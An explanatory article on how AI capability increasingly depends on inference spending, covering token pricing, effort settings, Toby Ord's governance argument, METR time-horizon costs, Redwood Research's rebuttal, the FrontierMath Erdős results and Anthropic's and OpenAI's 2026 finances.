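# Strategic consequences of peak AI capability depending on inference spending

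## What does it mean to pay for capability at the point of use?

Inference scaling means improving an AI system's performance on a task by using more computing power while the system works on it. For years, developers improved their systems chiefly by using more computing power to build them, which was done once and benefited every later user. With inference scaling, someone has to pay for the extra computing power each time the system is used. A given system's performance therefore depends partly on who is paying and how much, which affects access to AI, the economics of the industry, security and regulation. The size and duration of these effects are disputed.

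### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to continue a piece of text. Developers set the weights through training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word in a huge body of text, and after each prediction the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, for instance so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Training compute is the computation used in both stages, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, and inference compute is the computation each run uses.

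Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, compared a model to an employee in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Pre-training is like the employee's time at school, university and perhaps graduate school, and inference is like time on the job. An employee who has ten minutes to write a report for a client hands over whatever comes to mind, while one who has a thousand minutes can criticise the draft, rearrange it and show the client only the finished version. The schooling is a one-time expense, but the working hours have to be paid for again with every report.

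### How a bill is computed

Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000, according to *Pricing*, Anthropic's price list for its Claude models. Providers charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher price for output tokens, which it writes. The bill is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price.

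In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model on general sale, cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, shows the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small models cost far less. Claude Haiku 5.5 sells for $0.10 and $0.50, one-eightieth of the price of Fable 5.2.

A user who pastes in a web page and asks an ordinary question about it sends about 2,600 input tokens, which cost 2.1 cents on either of the two expensive models. The visible answer might be 500 tokens long, but these models first write out their working in what OpenAI calls reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns developers that they pay for these tokens even though they cannot see them. With 1,500 tokens of working, the output totals 2,000 tokens and costs 8 cents. The whole answer therefore costs about ten cents, compared with an eighth of a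 cent on Haiku.

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It issues a command, such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Anthropic gives a modest example: an hour of coding on the mid-priced Claude Opus 5.5, with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, costs 58 cents, including 8 cents for running time. In longer runs, input costs build up because the model rereads the whole transcript at each step. Providers reduce this cost by caching text the model has already processed and charging less to reread it. On Fable 5.2, cached text costs a fortieth of the normal input price.

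Suppose Fable 5.2 works through 400 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. This example uses illustrative token counts and Anthropic's prices.

| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the transcript from the cache | 160 million | $0.20 | $32 |
| Storing new text in the cache | 0.8 million | $10 | $8 |
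| Output: reasoning, commands, final answer | 0.4 million | $40 | $16 |
| Total | | | $56 |

That is more than 500 times the cost of the ordinary answer from the same model at the same list price. Without the cache, it would cost about $1,300.

The price list alone doesn't show what a task will cost, because the number of tokens used varies so much. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task. The two models have the same standard input and output prices, so the cost difference presumably comes from how many tokens each used. OpenAI sells Astra, and its comparison is not quite like for like. Fable ran at its highest setting and Astra one level below, and Fable's score left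 out nine of the 122 tasks.

### Ways to spend more on one task

The simplest way to pay for more capability at the point of use is to let the model reason for longer. This uses more tokens and takes more time, because the model writes its tokens one after another in a single stream.

OpenAI turned longer reasoning into a product on 12 September 2024, when it announced o1, the first of what the industry calls reasoning models. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces the announcement's chart of o1's accuracy on a hard mathematics benchmark. Accuracy rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) and, separately, with the inference compute the trained model used on each problem. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute.

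Two years on, customers can set how long a model reasons. Anthropic's *Effort* documents a control over how many tokens Claude uses, with levels of low, medium, high, "xhigh" and max. According to *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at low, always reasons at high, which is the default, and has no limit on reasoning depth at max. The guide calls the setting soft guidance, so choosing a level does not fix how much the customer spends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same five levels. Subscribers to the Claude app can also select an effort level, and Anthropic tells them that they will reach their usage limits sooner at higher effort.

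For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic recommends testing max effort where capability matters more than token cost, but warns of diminishing returns and of overthinking on simpler tasks. OpenAI suggests that developers using GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, start at medium effort and go higher only if the improvement justifies the extra time and tokens. But the scores that companies advertise mostly come from the top of the effort range. The benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* show each model at its highest available effort unless marked otherwise. Such a score is close to the model's peak capability, which is its best performance at the largest useful inference budget (the limit on tokens, money or time for one task), so a customer using the default setting may get worse results.

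A second method is to have the model attempt the same problem many times and keep the best attempt. This uses more streams and more tokens but adds hardly any waiting time, because the attempts can run in parallel. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. The real chance is probably lower, because attempts by one model tend to share its blind spots. A person or program also has to recognise the correct attempt. A proof checker or a set of software tests can do that, but nothing comparable exists for an essay on foreign policy. This fits Ord's observation that extra inference helps most where a solution is objectively verifiable.

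Parallel agents divide a job instead of repeating it. A lead agent gives each part to a subagent and combines the results. This again multiplies the streams and tokens, but it can take less time if the parts can be done independently. Anthropic reports that in its own testing Fable 5.2 coordinated hundreds of subagents, at times more than a thousand, on engineering work lasting days. If a thousand subagents each ran up the $56 bill above, the job would cost $56,000.

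Long runs with tools take more steps, which adds both time and tokens, and the tokens grow faster than the steps. In the example above, the model would reread 40 million tokens in a run of 200 steps and 160 million in a run of 400. Doubling the steps quadruples the rereading until the transcript fills the million tokens that Fable 5.2 can take in at once. Providers also charge for the tools themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both charge $10 per thousand web searches.

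Customers can also pay for speed alone. Anthropic's fast mode doubles the price per token and delivers output up to 2.5 times faster, while customers willing to wait can have work done in batches at half the standard price. Neither option makes the model better at the task, but fast mode leaves time for more reasoning before a deadline.

### Aiming the spending at hard tasks

All these methods work request by request, so a user can spend more only on the tasks that need it. Ord gives the example of spending 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simpler, more intuitive task. If a firm gives *k* times the usual budget to a fraction *f* of its tasks, its total bill is multiplied by 1 − *f* + *fk*. Giving one task in a thousand 1,000 times the usual budget therefore roughly doubles the bill, while giving every task that budget would multiply the bill by 1,000.

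Developers cannot aim extra training in this way. Scaling up pre-training generally produces a larger model, which needs more computation for each token whether the user wants a proof or a corrected typing error. But the increase per use is smaller than the increase in training. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord says that a tenfold scale-up of pre-training adds some cost to every use, whereas someone who seeks the same improvement through inference must "pay that full scaleup every time". Inference is therefore the cheaper way to get a few very good answers, but it is an expensive way to improve answers in general.

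Ord slightly overstates the contrast, because developers sell models in several sizes. A customer can send the typing errors to Haiku and the proof to Fable 5.2 to avoid paying for a large model on easy work. But the developer decides which sizes exist. A customer who needs more capability than the largest model provides can't pay for more training, but can keep spending more on inference, at least until performance plateaus.

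### Deployment or training: the origin of the debate

Ord first set out the wider consequences in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, in February 2025. The paper responded to press reports that the leading companies had built models much larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, but had gained little, possibly because they were running short of good text to train on. Ord reasoned that if developers could no longer get large improvements from more training compute, they would turn to inference compute, and that much of the existing thinking about AI policy was based on the older pattern of scaling up training.

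His argument depends on where the extra inference takes place. Inference at deployment serves a user's request, and its cost recurs with every request. During training, the developer can instead run a model at great length, collect the improved answers and train a model on them. The developer pays for this once, and the improvement is stored in the weights, so later users benefit from it without the long reasoning.

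AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017, used both. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made the combination much stronger than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the combination's moves, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days the program had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search, the final network rated 3,055, so the other 2,130 points depended on running the search for every move. Ord thinks a similar cycle might work for language models, but wrote in October 2025 that no company had yet visibly succeeded with one.

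If most of the growth in compute goes into deployment, Ord expects that fewer copies of each new model will run at once and that the first systems to match human workers will have a higher price. He expects stolen or openly published weights to be less valuable, and performance to be unequal between tasks and between users. He also expects that marginal costs (the cost of serving one more request) will be higher, that giant data centres on single sites will be less necessary, and that laws that identify dangerous models by their training compute will run into difficulties. If the growth goes into training, he predicts that outsiders will know less about the best models and that progress towards AI of human-level generality may speed up.

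The October 2025 revision, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, is more cautious. It says deployment scaling would "potentially undermine" governance by training compute, where the February version said "derail". The effects on weights became "somewhat" smaller, and Ord added that a thief who wants only a few dangerous answers might gain from inference scaling. He also moved the level at which pre-training might stall from roughly GPT-4 to roughly GPT-5. That shift of a model generation in eight months is reason for some suspicion of the premise, and Ord calls the stall disputed. He treats the two scenarios as pure cases and expects developers to scale inference in both places.

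Recent releases seem closer to that mixture than to a case where only longer runs produce better results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of long professional assignments, while using 22% fewer output tokens, according to the company's figures in IBTimes UK.

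## Is the best performance really out of reach for most users?

Three claims are often confused: that the hardest tasks cost more in total, that they cost more for each hour of human work they replace, and that ordinary users can't afford the best results. If the second is true, AI becomes less competitive with people as the work gets harder. Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the others. For example, a $10,000 bill could be low compared with a specialist's salary and still be far more than a student can afford.

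Hardly anyone disputes that harder tasks cost more in total. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is a largely critical reply to Ord from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It still accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and so cost more each time. The disagreement is about the hourly price and who can pay it.

### How Ord works out an hourly price

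METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, rates models by their 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, says in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) that METR finds people with suitable expertise and averages the times of those who succeed. Leaving out failed attempts probably understates what it costs to have people do the hardest tasks.

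METR found that AI agents' time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether the cost of reaching those time horizons was growing even faster. If so, he argued, METR's trend would be like Formula 1 racing, showing what is possible rather than what is practical.

METR's total spending doesn't show whether most users could afford a model's best performance, because METR tries to find that performance by running the model until the results stop improving, and sometimes long after that. Ord instead used a chart from METR's page on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025. The chart plots the time horizon each model reaches against the cost of the tokens it uses. At each point on a curve, he divided the cost of the task by its length in human hours to get the price of replacing one hour of human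 work.

Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly price lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord finds the cheapest such line that touches the curve. He calls the point where they touch the sweet spot, and the model's hourly price is lowest there. Beyond it, the horizon grows proportionally more slowly than spending. He also marks a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

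On the same chart, the cost of a human software engineer, at $120 an hour, rises almost in proportion to task length. Ord's readings for three of the models are below, with each price also shown as a share of that wage.

| Model and point on its curve | Price per human hour replaced | Share of engineer's wage |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4, start of final plateau | $13 | 11% |
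| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3, 1.5-hour tasks (its full horizon) | $350 | 292% |

Across all the models, sweet-spot prices differ by a factor of 100, while horizons differ by a factor of about 15. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly prices, both at saturation and at the sweet spot, where Ord calls the correlation weak but clear. He considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

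These are prices per attempt, and at the 50% horizon half the attempts fail. A task at o3's full horizon costs $525 to attempt, compared with $180 for the engineer. METR (2026) describes cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. By that measure, o3's task costs $1,050. Even that is probably too low, because repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reasons.

Ord has doubts about the OpenAI figures because METR seems to have estimated them from the price of o1. He thinks the true costs could be several times lower. If o3 cost a third as much, its $350 would drop to about $117, just under the engineer's wage. So the most striking result, an AI that costs more than a person, depends on the least certain numbers in the study.

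Some models also gave no answer until the last available moment, which makes their curves jump at the end and their plateaus hard to locate. The sample is small, and Ord inferred the exponential rise from a scatter of models without plotting hourly price against release date or calculating a trend line. He did find the same link between longer horizons and heavier use in a second METR chart, which covers more models and counts tokens instead of dollars. The gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest is smaller in that chart, which supports his suspicion about the prices.

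### Larger tasks or more compute per task?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks Ord's conclusion confuses two kinds of growth in spending. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a bill can grow because the model is doing a bigger job, which would also have cost more if a person had done it, or because the model uses more compute relative to what a person would have charged for the same job. Redwood counts only the second kind as inference scaling.

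Inference spending on a task can only usefully rise until it matches the cost of hiring a person, so a model that improves by going from 1% of the human cost to 100% makes a gain that can't be repeated. A model that improves by handling longer tasks, still at 1% of the human cost, has as much room to spend more as before, and its successor can improve the same way.

Redwood expects models to behave like people on shorter tasks, where a task twice as long costs about twice as much. Beyond some length, the compute needed grows faster than the task does. A better model is slightly cheaper at every length and can do longer tasks before this happens. If models have been improving this way, new ones do longer tasks at the same share of human cost, and this kind of progress brings AI no closer to the point where people are cheaper.

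The post's charts use invented data to show these shapes, and its account of 2025 is a suspicion. It also allows for exceptions. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and Redwood thinks some of the key advances probably came from using much more compute relative to human cost. Redwood suggests that where answers are easy to check, eight times the compute might double the time horizon over a wide range. Each doubling would then quadruple the cost relative to a person's, so three doublings would multiply it by 64.

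### What the two sides measure

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Ord already divides cost by the time a human would need, so his hourly price doesn't rise when a task costs more only because it is longer. On both accounts, AI is becoming less cost-competitive with people only if the cost of the longest tasks it can do grows faster than their length.

But the two sides look at different parts of the curve. Ord compares models at their sweet spots and near their ceilings, and hourly prices near a ceiling are bound to be high. Redwood holds spending at a fixed share of human cost and measures how long a task each new model can complete for that money. Both could be right, because the price at the ceiling can rise from one model to the next while the horizon available at 10% of human cost also gets longer.

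GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, nearly 25 times as much. The longer task accounts for a factor of 2.7, and the higher hourly price for a factor of 9.2. Most of the increase is inference scaling in Redwood's sense. A successor that did two-hour tasks at $13 an hour, GPT-5's rate for the 45-minute tasks, would cost $26 per task, but METR's headline figure wouldn't show the saving because it measures the best performance at any cost.

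The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found some evidence for Redwood's view. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Newer models generally did better at the same large budgets, more because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably than because they used fewer tokens. That resembles Redwood's picture of a new model that does more for the same money. However, some of the improvement appeared only at large budgets, so a user who stays with a small one would miss it. Results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, kept improving well beyond the usual budget, while results on some other benchmarks improved much less.

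A direct comparison with human workers fits Ord's picture better. METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement in speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. It then ran six agents and looked for the budget above which a person would achieve more for the same money. This ranged from zero to about $3,000. METR calls its estimate of human costs highly uncertain. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens alone wouldn't have changed the result much. METR also didn't test the newest models of the time, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* points out.

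### Sixty-eight unsolved problems at $300 each

Epoch AI has tested what inference spending can achieve on unsolved problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

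A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of Astra's run at roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Epoch's further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups, brought the total to five solved problems and over $220,000 in spending, or more than $44,000 per solution.

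The $20,000 is a corrected figure. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. The failed attempts therefore actually cost $545 to $572 each, and the whole run must have cost about $37,000. Epoch counts each failure as if it had stopped at the $300 limit, which is fair, since an attempt that fails with more money would also have failed with less. The mistake also led to an extra solution, at $405, to a problem that dates from 1931. Epoch left it out of the score because it was over the limit, but included it among the five.

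The rise from $10,000 to $44,000 can't be used to measure diminishing returns. Epoch varied the budget, the agent set-up and the number of tries in the later attempts, so nobody can tell what the extra money alone achieved. Luck mattered too, since Astra solved two of the problems in only one of three attempts. The comparison doesn't show how the other four models would have done with larger budgets, or what mathematicians would have charged. It also doesn't separate the cost of finding a proof from the cost of writing it in Lean, and a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it.

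Astra's 14 successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Together they cost about $4,600, or 2% of the $220,000. Nearly all the rest went on failures, including 172 attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Solutions were cheap for the problems Astra could solve, but Epoch couldn't know in advance which problems those were.

### What an ordinary user can buy

Whether the best result is affordable depends on what the user is trying to do. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271, which many individuals could afford. But someone who wanted to solve a particular problem from the list would probably have paid for a failed attempt. Only institutions and very rich individuals could afford a systematic search through all 68 problems.

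The choice of model also mattered more than the budget. Epoch allowed about $82,000 for the four other models, which used up their budgets without solving anything. The public couldn't yet buy Astra, so at the time of the test an ordinary user with plenty of money would have been limited to the models that failed. By 29 October, others had passed Epoch's own attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 solved problems, many of them from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

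The gap between public and unreleased models can be smaller than it seems, though. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions by Astra, then unreleased, to ten open mathematics problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that the public Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet access. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that both Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol had proved one of the results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Anthropic sells Claude, and eWeek notes that Alpöge's claim still needs a like-for-like public comparison. Anyone repeating the work also knew which problems an AI could solve, and knowing that would have saved Epoch most of what it spent on the Erdős problems.

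Large inference budgets are often affordable for hard tasks short of research mathematics. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on their benchmarks outside cybersecurity. At the current list price of Claude Fable 5.2, ten million tokens would cost $400 if the model generated all of them, and far less in a typical long run, where most tokens are cached text that the model rereads. A small firm could afford that for an important task, but not for every task. It might not get the same results, however, because in half the test conditions the model received automatic feedback on whether its answer was right, and many users have no such check.

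### Would the first human-level systems cost more than people?

In his GovAI report, Ord extends the argument to systems that don't exist yet. If human-level AI came from more pre-training, he thinks it might well cost much less than human labour, and its owners could deploy it immediately and spend the profits on chips to run more copies. If it came from more inference at deployment, each tenfold increase in inference could make the system up to ten times as expensive to run. Human-level systems might then cost more, for a time, than the workers they match. Policymakers could see demonstrations and safety researchers could study the systems before they transformed society.

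Ord recognises that "human-level" is an imprecise term, because AI is already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. He suggests looking at one job at a time and asking whether the first system to do it better than people costs more than the job's wages or less.

The answer depends on how far the system's starting price is below the wage. If an agent that costs $0.40 an hour, the lowest price in Ord's study, needed 100 times more inference to do an engineer's job properly, it would cost $40 an hour, a third of the engineer's wage. With the same increase, an agent that started at o3's best price of $40 would cost $4,000 an hour. Ord's data include both starting prices, so they don't show which is more likely.

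Jobs also mix easy and hard tasks, so what matters to an employer is the average cost. If replacing an engineer with AI costs $350 an hour for the hardest 5% of the hours (o3's disputed price) and $13 an hour for the rest, the average is about $30 an hour. The AI would cost more than the engineer on the hardest work but only a quarter as much overall. It would cost more overall only if the expensive work made up more than about a third of the hours.

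Ord's claim is most plausible for the first demonstration of human-level performance. Someone will probably attempt it with the best model available and the largest budget they can afford, so the first success is likely to come near that model's ceiling, where hourly prices are highest. But a later model might do the same work well below its own ceiling and much more cheaply. METR expects agents to eventually match people at every budget, at least on problems like the speedrun. How long the expensive period lasts also depends on how quickly prices fall, and Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

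Even during that period, some employers might pay more than the human wage for an AI agent because it works faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the agents tested so far are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, though Ord warns that systems which reach human level through heavy inference may be slower.

Mathematics may already be an exception to the pattern of AI starting out expensive. At the engineer's $120 an hour, $10,000 pays for about two weeks of work and $44,000 for about nine. Mathematicians had worked on many of the Erdős problems for decades, so Astra was probably cheaper than people from the beginning on the few it solved, even including its failures. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that solving problems is only part of a mathematician's job, because much of the work is finding the right question to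 ask.

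## How do recurring costs change the economics of AI?

A developer has to recover the costs of both training and inference from its customers. If *F* is the one-time training cost, *N* the number of uses and *c* the marginal cost, then:

average cost per use = *F*/*N* + *c*

As use grows, each use carries a smaller share of the training cost, but *c* stays the same.

Suppose two developers reach the same performance by different routes. On Route A, training costs $1 billion and each use costs one cent. On Route B, training costs only $100 million, but the model needs long reasoning, so each use costs $1. These invented figures give the following average costs.

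| Number of uses | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $10.01 | $2.00 |
| 1 billion | $1.01 | $1.10 |
| 10 billion | $0.11 | $1.01 |

Route B is cheaper up to about 909 million uses. Increasing the number of uses from 1 billion to 10 billion cuts route A's average cost by 89% but route B's by only 8%, because nearly all of B's cost recurs with every use.

Ord compares the older AI business to software, which costs a lot to develop and little to supply to one more customer. Companies with such costs set low prices to win customers, and their industry tends to end up with only a few firms. He expects this to change if the next hundredfold increase in compute goes into inference at deployment instead of pre-training.

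### A floor under prices

A developer that charges less than *c* loses money on every sale, so more customers add to the loss. On route A, *c* is one cent, so the developer can set a low price and recover the training cost as sales grow. On route B, *c* is $1, and growth can't make a lower price profitable.

Anthropic once charged its customers less than it spent on servers. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* cites a report that the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for servers, was minus 94% in 2024. That means it spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar that customers paid.

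That has changed. In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, as a company must before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* drew these figures from it, though the third and fourth rows are estimates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
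| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Computing for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Gross margin | 12% | 85% |

Anthropic now spends about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue. Inference can still be a major expense for the customer, because a ten-cent answer that costs 1.5 cents to compute has the same gross margin as a $56 agent run that costs $8.40. The margin shows only that Anthropic's prices were far above its cost of serving customers, which leaves room for competitors to push them down.

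Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts already took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The cost of running models is falling too. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency, without reducing its margins.

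### Meters and flat fees

One request can cost hundreds of times as much as another, and charging by the token passes that difference on to the customer. Many of Anthropic's customers pay this way, though individuals can also buy fixed monthly subscriptions, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Under metered billing, revenue rises with use. *Anthropic’s S-1*, OnlyCFO's commentary on the prospectus, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at 900%, meaning existing customers were together spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A few very heavy users may account for much of that increase.

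Under a flat fee, the provider pays for heavy use. If Anthropic's average margin applied to every product, which is a crude assumption, a $20 monthly subscription would cover the cost of about 1,300 ordinary answers from Claude Fable 5.2 but only two of the $56 agent runs. Heavy users also have the most reason to choose a flat fee. Providers can respond by limiting usage or by selling more expensive subscriptions to people who want more inference. Ord noted in 2025 that OpenAI was already charging ten times more for access to the model versions that used the most inference compute.

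Free services are even more exposed to inference costs. If a billion people each make ten requests a week, the provider pays $100 million a week at one cent per request and $10 billion at $1. OpenAI is in a similar position. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, so more than a billion use it without paying. OpenAI introduced advertising on ChatGPT in 2026 and expects it to improve margins. Advertising might pay for short answers, but it seems unlikely to pay for a day's work by an agent.

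### From profit to more copies

A high marginal cost slows the loop Ord described, in which the owners of cheap human-level AI spend their profits on running more copies. Suppose customers pay $2 per use on either route and the developer spends all its revenue on further uses. Each $2 buys 200 uses on route A, at a cent each, and two on route B, at $1 each. After three rounds, one initial use has grown into 8 million on route A and eight on route B.

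This assumes unlimited customers willing to pay $2 and unlimited chips at a constant price. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. On route A, the developer would therefore run out of chips almost immediately, and the total chip supply would limit how fast the loop could run. On route B, the loop might be slow enough that profits would limit its speed instead.

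### How much of the cost really recurs?

Ord's predictions depend on most of the growth in compute going to deployment, which hasn't happened at Anthropic. The company spent about $6.6 billion more on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, and only about a fifth of the increase went to serving paying customers. The share of this spending that went to serving them fell from at most 44% to at most 27%. These accounts don't look like route B, although some of the other spending was for running Claude internally, which is also inference, and a shortage of chips limited how much customers could use.

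These costs don't look quite like route A either. If *F* is the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, and *N* times *c* is the $2.38 billion for serving customers, then *F*/*N* is about 2.5 times *c*. If use grew tenfold and nothing else changed, the average cost would fall by 64%, closer to route A's 89% than to route B's 8%.

A developer pays the training cost in the formula again each time it replaces a model. OnlyCFO points out that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *N* is therefore the number of uses a model gets in a fairly short commercial life. To show the effect of this recurring cost, OnlyCFO counts half of all research and development spending as a cost of serving customers, which lowers Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 from 85% to about 55.5%. OnlyCFO acknowledges that the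 choice of half is arbitrary. Even so, a company that must keep replacing its models has a strong reason to find as many users as possible for each one, so economies of scale remain important.

Marginal cost can also rise when demand exceeds the capacity a company has booked. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed this mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The short-term rentals made up about half of the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives for Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure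 spending that quarter. Total compute costs were 58% of revenue, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, up from about 48% in the second quarter. Those totals include research, so they don't show how much more it cost to serve a customer.

OpenAI's finances are much weaker. In the third quarter it reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that the company forecasts spending $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, slightly more than the $840 billion it expects in revenue. Neither set of figures separates training from inference, so they don't show whether OpenAI loses money serving customers or developing models.

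### Could smaller firms compete?

Ord suggests that high marginal costs might let smaller firms into the industry. In the invented example, a newcomer with 1 billion uses on route A has an average cost of $1.01 per use, nine times that of an established firm with 10 billion. On route B, the newcomer's average cost is $1.10, only 9% higher than the established firm's $1.01. The newcomer also needs a tenth as much money for training on route B as on route A.

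This comparison assumes that both firms pay the same for inference. Suppose instead that the large firm pays 30% less for computing. Its average cost on route B falls to 71 cents, and the newcomer's $1.10 is now 55% higher. On route A, the same discount saves the large firm less than a third of a cent per use. Such a discount is therefore worth more in an industry that relies more on inference.

Large firms seem to get cheaper compute. Anthropic's multi-year contracts are cheaper than its short-term rentals, and few companies could sign them. They include about $161 billion for five-year leases on chips from Broadcom and at least $110 billion for Amazon's cloud over ten years. Even Anthropic, which hoped to list at up to about $1 trillion, tells investors that it competes for compute with richer companies, many of which own data centres and design their own chips, according to Financial Express'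 *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and offer competing models. Partner fees and marketing take another 19 cents from each dollar of Anthropic's revenue, more than it spends on serving customers.

Owning chips also means paying most of the cost of inference up front. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over an assumed five years, the up-front cost is $7.6 billion a year, or 89% of the annual total. An owner whose chips would otherwise stand idle gains from selling their time at any price above the running cost, while a competitor that rents chips has to recover the full rent.

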